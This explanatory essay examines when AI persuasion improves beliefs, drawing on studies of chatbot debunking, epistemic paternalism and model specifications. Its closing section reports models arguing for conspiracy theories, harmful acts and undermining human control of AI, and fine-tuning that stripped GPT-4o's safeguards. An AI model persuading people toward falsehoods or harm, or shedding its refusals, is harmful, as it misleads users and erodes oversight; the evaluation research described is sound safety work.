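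### When the persuader chooses the facts

This calculation treats an argument as either convincing or not. But the father also heard particular facts, and if they're true, it seems they should count as evidence no matter who chose them.

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a coin that comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky argues that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided which flips to report.

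| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips at random and reported the results | 0.89 |
| Wanted to suggest that the coin favours heads, and named any three heads | 0.59 |
| Named every head there was | 0.06 |

In the first case, each head doubles the odds, so they rise to 8 to 1. In the second, the report is much weaker evidence. A coin that favours tails still gives at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time, so the speaker could usually report three heads even with that coin. In the third, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

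Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* compares two people who write down which of two boxes contains a diamond. One examines the boxes before writing a conclusion. The other writes whatever the highest bidder wants and looks for supporting signs afterwards, so that conclusion depends on who paid more rather than on what is in the boxes. A chatbot instructed to argue for one side is like the second person.

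The third row of the table shows that listeners can sometimes learn from a persuader who could argue either side. If the persuader has tried its hardest and found only three heads in ten flips, that is strong evidence against its case, but only to a listener who knows there were ten flips. Someone hearing about vaccine safety for the first time doesn't know how many studies the chatbot could have chosen from.

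### The case for refusing to be moved

One response is to ignore clever arguments altogether. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Alexander found an eccentric theory of ancient history convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and eventually realised that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this subject. If true and false arguments sound equally good to you, sounding good is no evidence that an argument is true, and you should keep the view you started with. For Alexander, that was usually the view of mainstream experts.

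Whether this is wise depends on the persuader. If someone with 100 beliefs, 80 of them true, hears an argument against each one and refuses to change any, she keeps her 80 true beliefs. If she instead changes her mind whenever an argument convinces her, the ordinary persuader in the earlier table will correct 18 of her false beliefs and talk her out of 8 true ones, leaving her with 90 true beliefs. The other persuader will correct 19 and talk her out of 68, leaving her with 31.

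In the first case, refusing leaves her with 18 false beliefs that she could have corrected. A woman who is 80% sure that the Moon landings were faked would stay at 80%, however good the evidence against that claim. Refusing preserves whatever she already believes, including anything she picked up from an earlier clever argument. Alexander's habit of falling back on the experts' view reduces this problem, but it won't help someone who thinks the experts are part of the plot.

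The harm could be greater among experts. When a good physicist finds an argument about physics convincing, that is decent evidence that it's right, which is partly how new ideas spread through a field. If AI became able to convince physicists of false ideas as easily as true ones, they would have a reason to stop listening too, and true ideas would spread more slowly.

Yudkowsky warns that "the persuader chose those facts" can become an excuse for ignoring any evidence you dislike. People who care enough to have taken a side probably already know the best arguments for it. A new fact for the other side is still evidence to them, because they have little reason to think the persuader is hiding good arguments for their view that they haven't heard. People who have heard only one side of an unfamiliar question should be more careful. The father has heard plenty about autism from his friends,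 so the chatbot's one-sidedness is a poor reason for him to dismiss what it tells him about the studies.

Yudkowsky also mentions the remedy courts use, which is to hear from two opposed arguers. Each has a motive to present the facts the other leaves out, so together they can be almost as useful as one honest investigator. A chatbot that can argue either side could play both parts. The method works less well on questions with many possible answers, and it depends on the chatbot arguing equally hard for each side.

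### Checking the facts

Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that people can check evidence without trusting the speaker. The father can look up the study and see whether researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children. If they did, he no longer has to rely on the chatbot's word for that fact.

He can't do this for every claim in a conversation that contains 37, but he could check a few. If 30% of the claims are inaccurate, as estimated for the most persuasive chatbot settings in the British political experiments, checking three at random will turn up at least one inaccurate claim about two thirds of the time, and checking ten will do so more than 97% of the time. Few people will check ten, though, and no number of these checks would reveal what the chatbot left out.

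People can check an argument's logic without doing any research. MIT Media Lab reports that deceptive AI explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation, but that noticing logically invalid statements could help people tell when an AI is deceiving them. This helps only against bad reasoning, since a valid argument can start from an invented study.

*Language models are persuasive* (Stafford, 2025) gives a more general reason for optimism. In the large political experiments, chatbots persuaded mainly with evidence and argument, as people do, so there are no "Words of Power" that unlock someone's mind. AI mostly makes more persuasive conversations possible, because each one used to need a human on both sides.

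Stafford compares chatbots to books, which have been able to spread lies persuasively for thousands of years without making readers helpless. Someone pushed toward one view by a chatbot will probably also meet arguments for the other side, and can talk to friends or read fact-checkers. If chatbots start to lie, Stafford expects people to trust them less, which would make them less persuasive. The better case should have the advantage in the long run, though falsehoods may prevail for a while.

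The evidence supports Stafford on how AI persuades. But Deller's argument requires only false claims that sound like evidence, not magic words. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain drew the opposite conclusion to Stafford from the same research, because the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. On this reading, the chatbots' influence comes from "volume and fluency". Stafford accepts the finding on accuracy and says it sounds like bullshit in the philosophical sense, meaning talk intended to sound right whether or not it is true.

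The prediction that liars will lose people's trust is also too optimistic when listeners can't check the claims. They would first have to discover the lies, and listeners in the expert comparison were very bad at noticing false claims. Withdrawing trust is a crude defence, because someone who stops trusting all chatbots will ignore the accurate ones too.

The comparison with books has another weakness. Thousands of people read the same book, so one reviewer can expose its errors for all of them. But a chatbot can write a different argument for each person, and often nobody else will see it.

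### Whether people are too vigilant to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than critics of new technology tend to assume. Citing Mercier's work, McKenna (2025) argues in *Sophistry on steroids?* that there may be limits on how persuadable people are. People evolved to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which is one reason propaganda and advertising usually have small effects.

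*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found some evidence of this vigilance towards AI, as people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. But warning conspiracy believers that the chatbot would try to change their minds made little difference in the study by Costello and colleagues. The usual warning signs may also be missing. A human liar may hesitate or have an obvious stake in the outcome, but a chatbot with hidden instructions may write in the same calm tone as an honest one.

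Vigilance makes being convinced better evidence only if it blocks a larger share of arguments for false claims than for true ones. Suppose it halved both of the stronger persuader's success rates, from 95% and 85% to 47.5% and 42.5%. The listener would change her mind half as often, but when an argument did convince her, her credence should still rise only to 0.22, because the ratio of the two rates is the same. In the quiz experiments, vigilance seemed to block more of the false claims than the true ones for people who already knew something about the subject, but not for people who were guessing.

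### Judging the persuader instead of the argument

McKenna takes a position between people who fear irresistible AI and people who expect it to change little. On this view, it is not irrational to be persuaded by a chatbot that offers real reasons. Someone who considers its arguments against a tax, finds them good and becomes less sure that the tax should rise is responding to evidence as they should.

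McKenna accepts that people often can't assess the data in an argument and have to judge its source. But humans also lie and make mistakes, so having to rely on the source counts against AI only if AI is clearly less reliable than humans. The alternatives also matter, because nobody can work everything out alone. A very well-informed and trustworthy friend would be better than a chatbot, but such friends are rare, and a badly informed friend would be worse.

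This is a good answer to the claim that people should never let a chatbot persuade them, but a weaker one to Deller, because McKenna mostly sets aside bad actors and considers companies that offer genuine arguments for conclusions they endorse. Listeners usually can't tell whether they're dealing with that kind of persuader. McKenna also assumes that AI is roughly as persuasive as humans and doubts that it will ever do much better, which the later comparison with expert persuaders makes harder to believe.

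McKenna's point about sources suggests the most promising reply to the sceptical argument, which is that a defeater can itself be defeated. If you learn that the blue light was off when you looked at the widget, you can trust your eyes again. Similarly, a known record of accuracy could restore the value of a chatbot's argument.

Suppose a chatbot chooses its own side, and independent tests show that it argues for 90% of the true claims people ask it about and only 10% of the false ones. Its decision to argue for a claim should then raise a listener's credence in that claim from 0.2 to 0.69, even if it could have argued the other side equally convincingly. The listener is relying more on the chatbot's choice of side than on the quality of its argument, much as a patient relies on a good doctor's diagnosis. If someone else assigned the side, the choice gives the listener no evidence about whether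 the claim is true.

This reply still holds when the listener can't check the claims, as long as somebody else has checked them. The chatbot's reputation among its users isn't enough. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that companies have a commercial reason to avoid obvious falsehoods but not necessarily less obvious ones. A chatbot could therefore satisfy its users and still have a poor record on the questions they can't judge. A good record under one operator's instructions also may not carry over to another's.

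People may also disagree about the record. McKenna notes that any rule for using persuasive AI responsibly will run into disputes about what is true, and gives the example of a new vaccine. A parent who thinks health agencies hide injuries won't accept a score that those agencies helped to calculate.

The father can still ask whether this chatbot would have told him if the studies had found more autism among vaccinated children. If it would have, its recommendation is a reason to think the vaccine is safe. If it was instructed to promote vaccination whatever the studies show, its recommendation is not evidence of safety, and he should rely only on the facts he can confirm elsewhere.

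### When many people rely on the same source

McKenna mainly worries about who supplies the arguments. A chatbot is an "arguer for hire", like the Sophists of ancient Greece, who made a living by teaching people how to argue. That alone might be tolerable, because people can't think of every argument themselves and depend on others to supply a fair sample from each side, in what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments". But AI can produce huge numbers of arguments, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could end up deciding which arguments most people hear, and even with good intentions they could get the balance wrong.

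Burtell and Woodside also warn that if most of a society's persuasive power comes from machines, people's beliefs may become highly correlated with those of the machines, and so depend on the small group that runs the machines.

Relying on the same source can be a problem even if the source is usually accurate. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of being wrong about something. If their errors are independent, about 100 of them will be wrong, and the other 900 can point out the mistake. If they all believe the same chatbot, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is the same, but usually nobody is wrong, and one time in ten all 1,000 are, with nobody among them to point out the mistake.

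Shared sources also make second opinions less useful. If three friends are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three repeat what the same chatbot told them, the majority is right only 80% of the time, although their agreement looks just as reassuring.

Burtell and Woodside gave this warning in 2023 as a conditional prediction, and people still get arguments from newspapers, relatives and competing chatbots. But the possibility limits how far anyone can rebut the sceptical argument with a chatbot's record of accuracy. Each person may have good reason to trust the most accurate chatbot available, but if everyone does, they lose the independent opinions that would help them discover its mistakes.

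## When being persuaded leaves a person with better beliefs

The woman who was 80% sure that the US government faked the Moon landings is now 66% sure, so she is closer to the truth. Whether her beliefs are better also depends on why she changed her mind and how well she now understands the subject.

### Accuracy, justification and understanding

A belief is accurate if it is close to the truth, and justified if the person holds it for good reasons. Understanding means seeing how the facts fit together, well enough to explain them and work out the answer to a new question.

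Philosophers disagree about which of these goods count. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* describes Alvin Goldman as measuring improvement only by the true beliefs a person gains and the false ones they avoid. Duncan Pritchard also counts better understanding and better intellectual habits. Jackson calls the accuracy-only view popular but controversial, and would also count justified belief and knowledge.

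The table shows how accuracy and justification can come apart.

| | Sound route | Unsound route |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion | The father learns from large, careful studies that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism | A chatbot posing as a nurse convinces him of the same thing with a made-up story |
| False conclusion | In 1975, a patient accepts her doctor's well-supported view that stress and acid cause most stomach ulcers | A chatbot uses invented laboratory reports to convince someone that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals |

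The father who believes the "nurse" is as accurate as the father who learns about the studies, but he will have no reason to keep his belief if he discovers the lie. The patient was wrong, since researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium, but she believed what the best evidence supported, and people who do that will usually be right. The person who trusts the invented reports gains neither accuracy nor good evidence.

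The father could accept the studies without understanding why his friend's son seemed to change after the injection. Once he sees that the change and the injection happened at the same age by coincidence, he can make sense of similar stories himself.

Giving people the answer can even hinder understanding. In Croce's example, a young mathematician is working through a famous solved problem from the beginning to understand it fully. His supervisor forgets why he is doing this and tells him the solution. The young mathematician already knew it, so he gains no new true belief and loses the chance to work out why it is right.

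### Scoring accuracy

Squared error is a simple way to score accuracy. It is the square of the difference between a person's credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The woman's error on the Moon landings fell by nearly a third, from 0.64 (0.80²) to about 0.44 (0.66²).

Squaring the difference matters because the plain difference rewards overconfidence. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. Someone with a credence of 0.7 has an expected plain error of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while someone who is certain of the claim has an expected plain error of 0.30. With squaring, the first person's expected error falls to 0.21, while the overconfident person's stays at 0.30.

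Squared error also depends on how a change is spread across people. Take the earlier example of ten people who start at 80, and suppose the claim is false. If all ten drop to 66, their average squared error falls by 0.20. If two drop to 10 and the rest don't move, the average rating is also 66, but the error falls by only 0.13. This is because each point of movement towards the truth removes more error when a person is further from it. Counting only the people who cross the midpoint would favour the second outcome, since two people cross it there and nobody does in the first.

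We can use this score to ask how often a chatbot has to argue for the right side. In the experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, GPT-4o moved belief by similar amounts in both directions. Using round numbers, take people who start at 0.55 on a false claim:

- A 12-point fall takes them to 0.43 and lowers their error by about 0.12.
- A 14-point rise takes them to 0.69 and raises their error by about 0.17.

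The rise in belief in the falsehood adds more error than the fall removes, because error grows faster the further a belief gets from the truth. Persuasion therefore makes these people more accurate on average only if roughly 60% or more of the conversations argue against the falsehood.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of chatbots' effect on the public. It assumes that everyone moves by the average amount, that both kinds of change last equally long, and that the claims are false. The last assumption roughly fits the experiments. When Costello and colleagues had a language model with web search check the theories their participants named, it rated 91% as false and 2% as true.

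Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims greatly lowers the break-even share. In the experiment that gave GPT-4o this instruction, the fall was about 11 points and the rise about 5, which lowers the break-even share to around 35%.

### What makes a conversation beneficial

People can't measure how accurate their own beliefs are on an open question, because they would need to know the answer. But several features of a conversation make it more likely to improve their beliefs, and a few are necessary.

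| Condition | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports the claim | Yes, except by luck |
| The choice of side depends on the evidence | Yes, over many conversations |
| The reasons are accurate and representative | For justification, but not for accuracy |
| The listener can check the reasons | No, but it helps |
| The listener can object and get an answer | No, but it helps, especially if the AI is wrong |
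| The listener's confidence ends closer to what the evidence warrants | Yes |
| The conversation doesn't damage the listener's reasoning or misplace their trust | Only if the damage would outweigh the gain |
| The result beats what the person would otherwise have met | Yes, for an overall benefit |

A persuader can guarantee that the evidence supports a claim, but not that the claim is true. A bad case for an unlikely claim sometimes leads people to a true belief, but a persuader who regularly argues for such claims will leave most listeners with worse beliefs.

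Persuasion reliably improves people's beliefs only if someone, not necessarily the AI, chooses which side to argue by looking at the evidence. In most of the debunking experiments, the researchers chose the side, and participants benefited because most of the theories they believed were false. If an operator chooses the side for money or votes, any benefit to the listener is a coincidence.

Some models seem less likely than others to argue for false claims when told to. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for participants' conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88–97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, and participants' belief fell by an average of 14 points.

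GPT-5.2 may have been following the evidence, or it may have been avoiding anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. The sample had too few true theories to distinguish these explanations. A better test would include real conspiracies, such as the tobacco industry's effort to hide the dangers of smoking. A model that follows the evidence should argue that those conspiracies happened.

**Accurate and representative reasons.** Reasons are representative if they give the listener roughly the same impression as the whole body of evidence would. Spending half of a conversation on the idea that vaccines cause autism would badly misrepresent the research, so being representative doesn't require giving both sides equal time. The main reasons for the listener's belief have to be accurate, but a wrong date or a slightly wrong percentage may do no harm.

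Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a persuader can mislead people using only rational persuasion, by choosing who sees which arguments. For example, a health agency could describe the autism studies to parents who worry that the measles vaccine causes autism, but tell parents who worry about side effects only how dangerous measles is. Each message would be accurate, but the second group would be left with a poor understanding of the side effects.

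Leaving out an awkward fact can also make a person's other beliefs worse. Suppose the chatbot doesn't mention the small risk of a seizure because it predicts that the father would give it too much weight. He reaches the right conclusion about autism, but if his daughter then has one of these seizures, he won't know that it is a recognised and usually harmless side effect, and he may decide the chatbot was wrong about everything.

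If the father can check the reasons he is given, he can stop relying on the chatbot. He doesn't strictly need such reasons, because he can also be justified in trusting a source with a good independent record.

The chance to object adds relatively little to accuracy. In experiments by Costello and colleagues on why debunking works, a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation. The chance to reply may do more for understanding, since a person can ask about a step they didn't follow, but the experiments measured only belief.

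**The right amount of confidence.** Suppose a listener is 50% confident in the earlier claim, which has a 70% chance of being true. Her expected squared error is 0.25. If a chatbot raises her confidence to 70%, the error falls to 0.21. If it raises her confidence to 95%, the error rises to 0.27, and she would have been better off without the conversation, even though the claim is probably true. For her belief to improve, she has to end closer to 70% than she began, though not exactly there.

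Persuasion can overshoot, leaving a person more confident in a claim than the evidence warrants. The risk is greater on uncertain questions, such as the origin of COVID-19 or a gunman's motive three days after a shooting. It doesn't arise for a woman who is still 66% sure that the Moon landings were fake, because the evidence supports moving her much further. A developer who rewards a model for changing people's beliefs as much as possible is not training it to stop once their confidence matches the evidence.

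A conversation about one claim can affect a person's beliefs about others. In a study by Costello and colleagues, arguing for one conspiracy theory also raised people's belief in theories the conversation hadn't mentioned, and arguing against one lowered it. A general drop in belief in conspiracies is an improvement only if it doesn't lead people to dismiss real ones.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so higher trust can improve or worsen their beliefs, depending on whether the chatbot they talk to is accurate. People would benefit from learning to tell accurate chatbots from misleading ones.

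In the experiment with the four newer models, debunking also changed what participants said they would share on social media. They wrote mock posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22 points. With the three models that usually argued for the theories when asked, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by at most 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

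Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share in public because false posts can harm their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, the 60% break-even share is too pessimistic for society as a whole, because correct beliefs would spread further than false ones.

### What the person would otherwise have met

A conversation can improve someone's beliefs but still help less than something else she could have done with the time. The chatbot reduced the woman's error on the Moon landings to 0.44. If she would otherwise have talked to her sister, an engineer who could have lowered her belief that the landings were faked to 50%, her error would have been 0.25. If she would otherwise have watched a video that raised that belief to 90%, her error would have been 0.81. The chatbot was therefore worse for her beliefs than her sister would have been, but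 much better than the video.

Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about political persuasion, much of which is already selective or misleading. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than expert human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Replacing a canvasser with AI could therefore leave voters better or worse informed, depending on the model. The researchers also worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

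The available comparisons don't show that AI is always the best option. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Luettgau and others that found conversational AI to be about as effective as internet searches at increasing political knowledge. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of 811 and 838 Americans. A chatbot reduced polarisation about as much as paid human persuaders and a fixed text did, although people enjoyed the chatbot more.

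The case for AI is stronger where the alternatives are weak. After the two recent shootings, for example, a chatbot did much better than a list of known facts. But we don't know how often AI conversations replace a worse source, a better one or nothing at all. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers need to know this before they can estimate the effect on society.

### Improving people's beliefs without asking

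The participants in the conspiracy experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but they hadn't asked anyone to correct their beliefs. A company could go further and have its chatbot quietly steer every user away from beliefs the company considers false. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism: interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs.

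Goldman's standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury. The jurors would probably give the record too much weight, so they may reach a more accurate verdict with less evidence. Croce sets out a later definition by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, on which an act is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. It interferes with a person's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
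2. The person interfering doesn't consult them about it.
3. The purpose is to improve their beliefs or understanding.

A chatbot is paternalistic by this definition if it hides the risk of seizures to protect the father from a mistake, but not if it answers his questions accurately, since he can still inquire however he likes.

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such interference in some cases because people overestimate how well they reason. Most of us can see why others need advice and reasoning aids, but not why we do. If so, optional help will miss many of the people who need it most. One of Croce's examples is a health department that makes doctors use statistical prediction models, because doctors tend to overrate their own judgement.

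But Ahlstrom-Vij requires evidence that the interference is very likely to benefit everyone it affects, compared with the relevant alternatives. Other considerations, such as health or privacy, must also not count against it. Debunking conversations improve average accuracy, but nearly half of participants in one experiment didn't lower their belief at all, so it would be hard to show that everyone benefits.

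Critics think that interfering with people's inquiries to improve their beliefs, known as epistemic paternalism, neglects their right to run those inquiries themselves. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, also presents its defenders with a dilemma about why better beliefs are valuable. If better beliefs are valuable because they improve people's lives, defenders have to show that the interference does this, as with any other paternalism. It would be hard to show that correcting someone's belief about the Moon landings improves their life. If better beliefs are valuable in themselves, it is unclear why their value should outweigh a person's right to decide what to look into.

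Defenders can reply with Pritchard's argument, reported by Croce, that a small intrusion today may give someone more freedom and autonomy later. The argument is plausible for a teacher who makes a child learn long division, but much weaker for an assistant that secretly filters what an adult reads, because the adult doesn't learn to do the filtering.

Croce also argues that expertise alone doesn't justify interfering. The supervisor who gave away the solution was a leading mathematician, but she had forgotten what her student needed. A chatbot may similarly have more information about vaccines than the father does but almost none about what he has read, whom he trusts or what he wants from the conversation.

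The philosopher Tsai argues that even giving someone good reasons can be paternalistic. It can be insulting and intrusive if the persuader does it because they don't trust the other person to recognise or weigh the reasons alone. A chatbot that brought up vaccine studies whenever the father asked for a recipe would fit this description, even if the studies were accurate. Bondy (2024) replies that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, so the debate about interfering with inquiry also applies to it.

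Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, stresses the opposite risk, that never arguing with people can also be disrespectful, because giving them reasons on moral questions is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. The father might reasonably resent a chatbot that detected his mistake but didn't mention it on the assumption that he wouldn't listen.

A chatbot can avoid most of this dispute by asking first. It can offer, in a single sentence, to go through the evidence against a theory, and in the experiments debunking worked almost as well when people were warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Secret correction is therefore hard to justify under Ahlstrom-Vij's own standard, because asking is one of the alternatives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a proposal for how to train AI models, is stricter and lists both epistemic paternalism and propaganda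 as violations of people's epistemic autonomy.

Ahlstrom-Vij could answer that those participants had already joined a paid study. In ordinary use, many people would decline the offer, and they may be the ones with the least accurate beliefs. That is a drawback of asking. But an operator who secretly corrects people will also change the minds of some who were right, and those people won't know they have anything to object to.

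### When the listener was right

Suppose a woman is 70% sure that the chemical plant where she works is dumping waste at night, because she has seen the lorries. A chatbot that knows only the company's published reports persuades her to lower her estimate to 50%. If the plant is dumping waste, her squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

A chatbot that argued against every theory in the conspiracy experiments would still improve accuracy on average, because so few of the theories were true. But it would mislead the people who were right, including those who knew something nobody had published. The estimate that 91% of the theories were false doesn't account for unpublished evidence, because the model that checked them relied on what it could find on the web.

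Well-supported views also change. Jones and Bergen note that many claims once considered true no longer are, and that judgements about truth are always provisional. In 1975, the patient with the ulcer would have struggled to argue with a chatbot trained on the medical textbooks of the day, and so would a doctor who suspected a bacterium.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards to stop AI systems from telling falsehoods, warns that every method of deciding what is true makes mistakes, and that giving one method official status could prevent people from correcting them. A government might take control of the method for propaganda or censorship, or accepted views might become harder to challenge. The proposal therefore aims to prevent only egregious untruths, and says that AI systems should be free to suggest unconventional theories.

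The best reason to let listeners object is that they may be right. Letting them object may add little to the average fall in conspiracy belief, but it lets the woman at the plant bring up what she has seen. This protects her only if the chatbot can change its position. A chatbot instructed to lower her belief may answer every point she makes without ever becoming less confident. A better one would treat the lorries as evidence and suggest what could settle the matter, such as a water test downstream.

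### Questions with no agreed answer

Squared error can be calculated only when there is a right answer to compare a belief with. People don't agree on how many immigrants a country should admit, and some philosophers doubt that moral questions have correct answers at all. Even if they do, nobody has a neutral way to score people's answers.

Researchers have nevertheless used AI to change people's moral and political views, often in ways the researchers consider an improvement. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 American adults talk to an AI about either immigration or smartphones. Right after the conversation, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the group that discussed immigration. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, an experiment by Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), conversations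 with GPT-4o that appealed to people's own moral values raised support for transgender rights.

These changes may well be good, but calling them good relies on a moral judgement, such as that prejudice is wrong, rather than on evidence that participants' beliefs became more accurate. A useful check is to ask whether we would still say people's reasoning had improved if the same method had moved them the other way.

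AI might be able to persuade people to see another group as less separate from their own. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o talked with 658 White Americans about Latin American immigrants. The model presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate. The first two framings made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group. People whose own language shifted towards a shared identity were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, and those whose language shifted towards separation were less willing. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that framing could strengthen a boundary as well as weaken it.

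Some moral views depend on factual claims, which can still be judged by their accuracy. If a man dislikes a minority because he thinks its members secretly run the banks, a chatbot can correct that false belief, but this may not change his attitude. Rabb and colleagues point out that prejudice may lead people to believe antisemitic conspiracy theories, in which case the prejudice could survive the correction.

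Talking to an AI may also reduce hostility between political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI representing the other party. It compares this with an equally polite AI conversation about something apolitical, so courtesy alone shouldn't explain the drop in animosity. This benefit doesn't require an agreed answer, because people can dislike their opponents less without either side giving up its views.

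Bringing the two sides' opinions closer together doesn't always improve their beliefs. Suppose one person gives a true claim a credence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, and a chatbot moves both to 0.5. Their average squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.25, but the person who was nearly right is now much less accurate. On a question of values, we can't tell whose view was closer to right in the first place.

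Relying on the AI's judgement is also harder to defend on moral questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Landes and others that found people defer to AI moral advice, though not blindly. A patient can trust an AI's diagnosis because someone has checked its earlier diagnoses against what patients actually had. Nobody can build a similar record for its views on abortion, so a listener needs reasons she accepts herself.

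An AI can improve a person's beliefs even if she keeps her position. It can correct the facts she relies on, point out where two of her principles conflict, and describe the other side's reasons in terms its supporters would accept. Someone who opposes a new housing development may oppose it just as firmly afterwards, and still have gained if she now knows how it would affect rents and why her neighbours want it.

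## What developers, rules and users can do

Whether a conversation with a chatbot improves a user's beliefs depends mostly on things the user doesn't control, such as which side the chatbot argues for and whether its facts are accurate. Developers, lawmakers and outside testers have more control over these, though users can also protect themselves in a few ways.

### Refusing to argue for harmful or false claims

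In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse to argue for harmful claims, using a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. The test counts attempts at persuasion, whether or not they would succeed, so researchers can cover subjects like terrorist recruitment without trying to radicalise a real person.

The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories, which range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and harmful acts such as mass murder. GPT-4o plays a user who starts out rejecting the claim, and the model under test is told to persuade this user over three rounds. Another copy of GPT-4o then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. On a sample of messages, it agreed with the majority of three human judges 84% of the time.

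Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most did so on conspiracy theories. On the plainly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in around 30% of cases. GPT-4o tried on 59 of the 100 topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime but not persuading someone else to commit one.

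FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the project, sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models from all three companies then made far fewer attempts to persuade, according to FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Google's improvement didn't last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, even for the sexual abuse of children.

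Gemini's behaviour also depended on details unrelated to harm. It still tried to persuade in 75% of cases when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one calling the conversation a research study and the other telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. It tried in about 90% of cases when set to do little reasoning before answering, and in about 25% when set to do a lot. Developers can train a model to refuse these requests, but they need to test each new version again.

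Refusing to argue for false claims is much less common. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. In the experiment on participants' own conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for them, but three other leading models usually complied. Instructing a model to use only accurate claims also helps, but this depends on the operator choosing to do so.

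Refusals also fail against someone willing to retrain the model. Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's service for customising models to remove GPT-4o's safeguards, and it then argued for 93–100% of the topics in each harmful category. People who download an open model don't need to get past a company's checks. Refusals therefore make casual misuse harder, but they won't stop a well-funded propaganda operation.

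### What developers tell their models about persuasion

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records. In one example, a user insisted that the Earth is flat. In the reply OpenAI preferred, the model stated the scientific consensus and then said it wasn't there to persuade the user. Under that default, a chatbot would debunk conspiracy theories only if someone instructed it to.

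OpenAI later replaced this default with rules about how a model may influence people. The early 2025 version prohibited selective framing and hidden agendas behind a claim of neutrality, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes OpenAI's rule against lying, which also covers misleading people with true statements by "omitting important context".

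In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Models should approach questions objectively by default and shouldn't adopt a viewpoint just because they think the user wants to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. It should point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI kept its red lines, the limits it applies to every use. In the previous version, these prohibited targeted or large-scale manipulation.

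But users and developers can still ask a chatbot for a particular perspective. This is reasonable for a student practising for a debate, who knows the chatbot is arguing for one side. It is riskier when the developer makes the request, because the person using the chatbot may never see it.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution, the document it uses to shape its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, it tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to itself. One of Anthropic's reasons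 is that Claude talks to so many people that even slight nudges could have a large effect on society.

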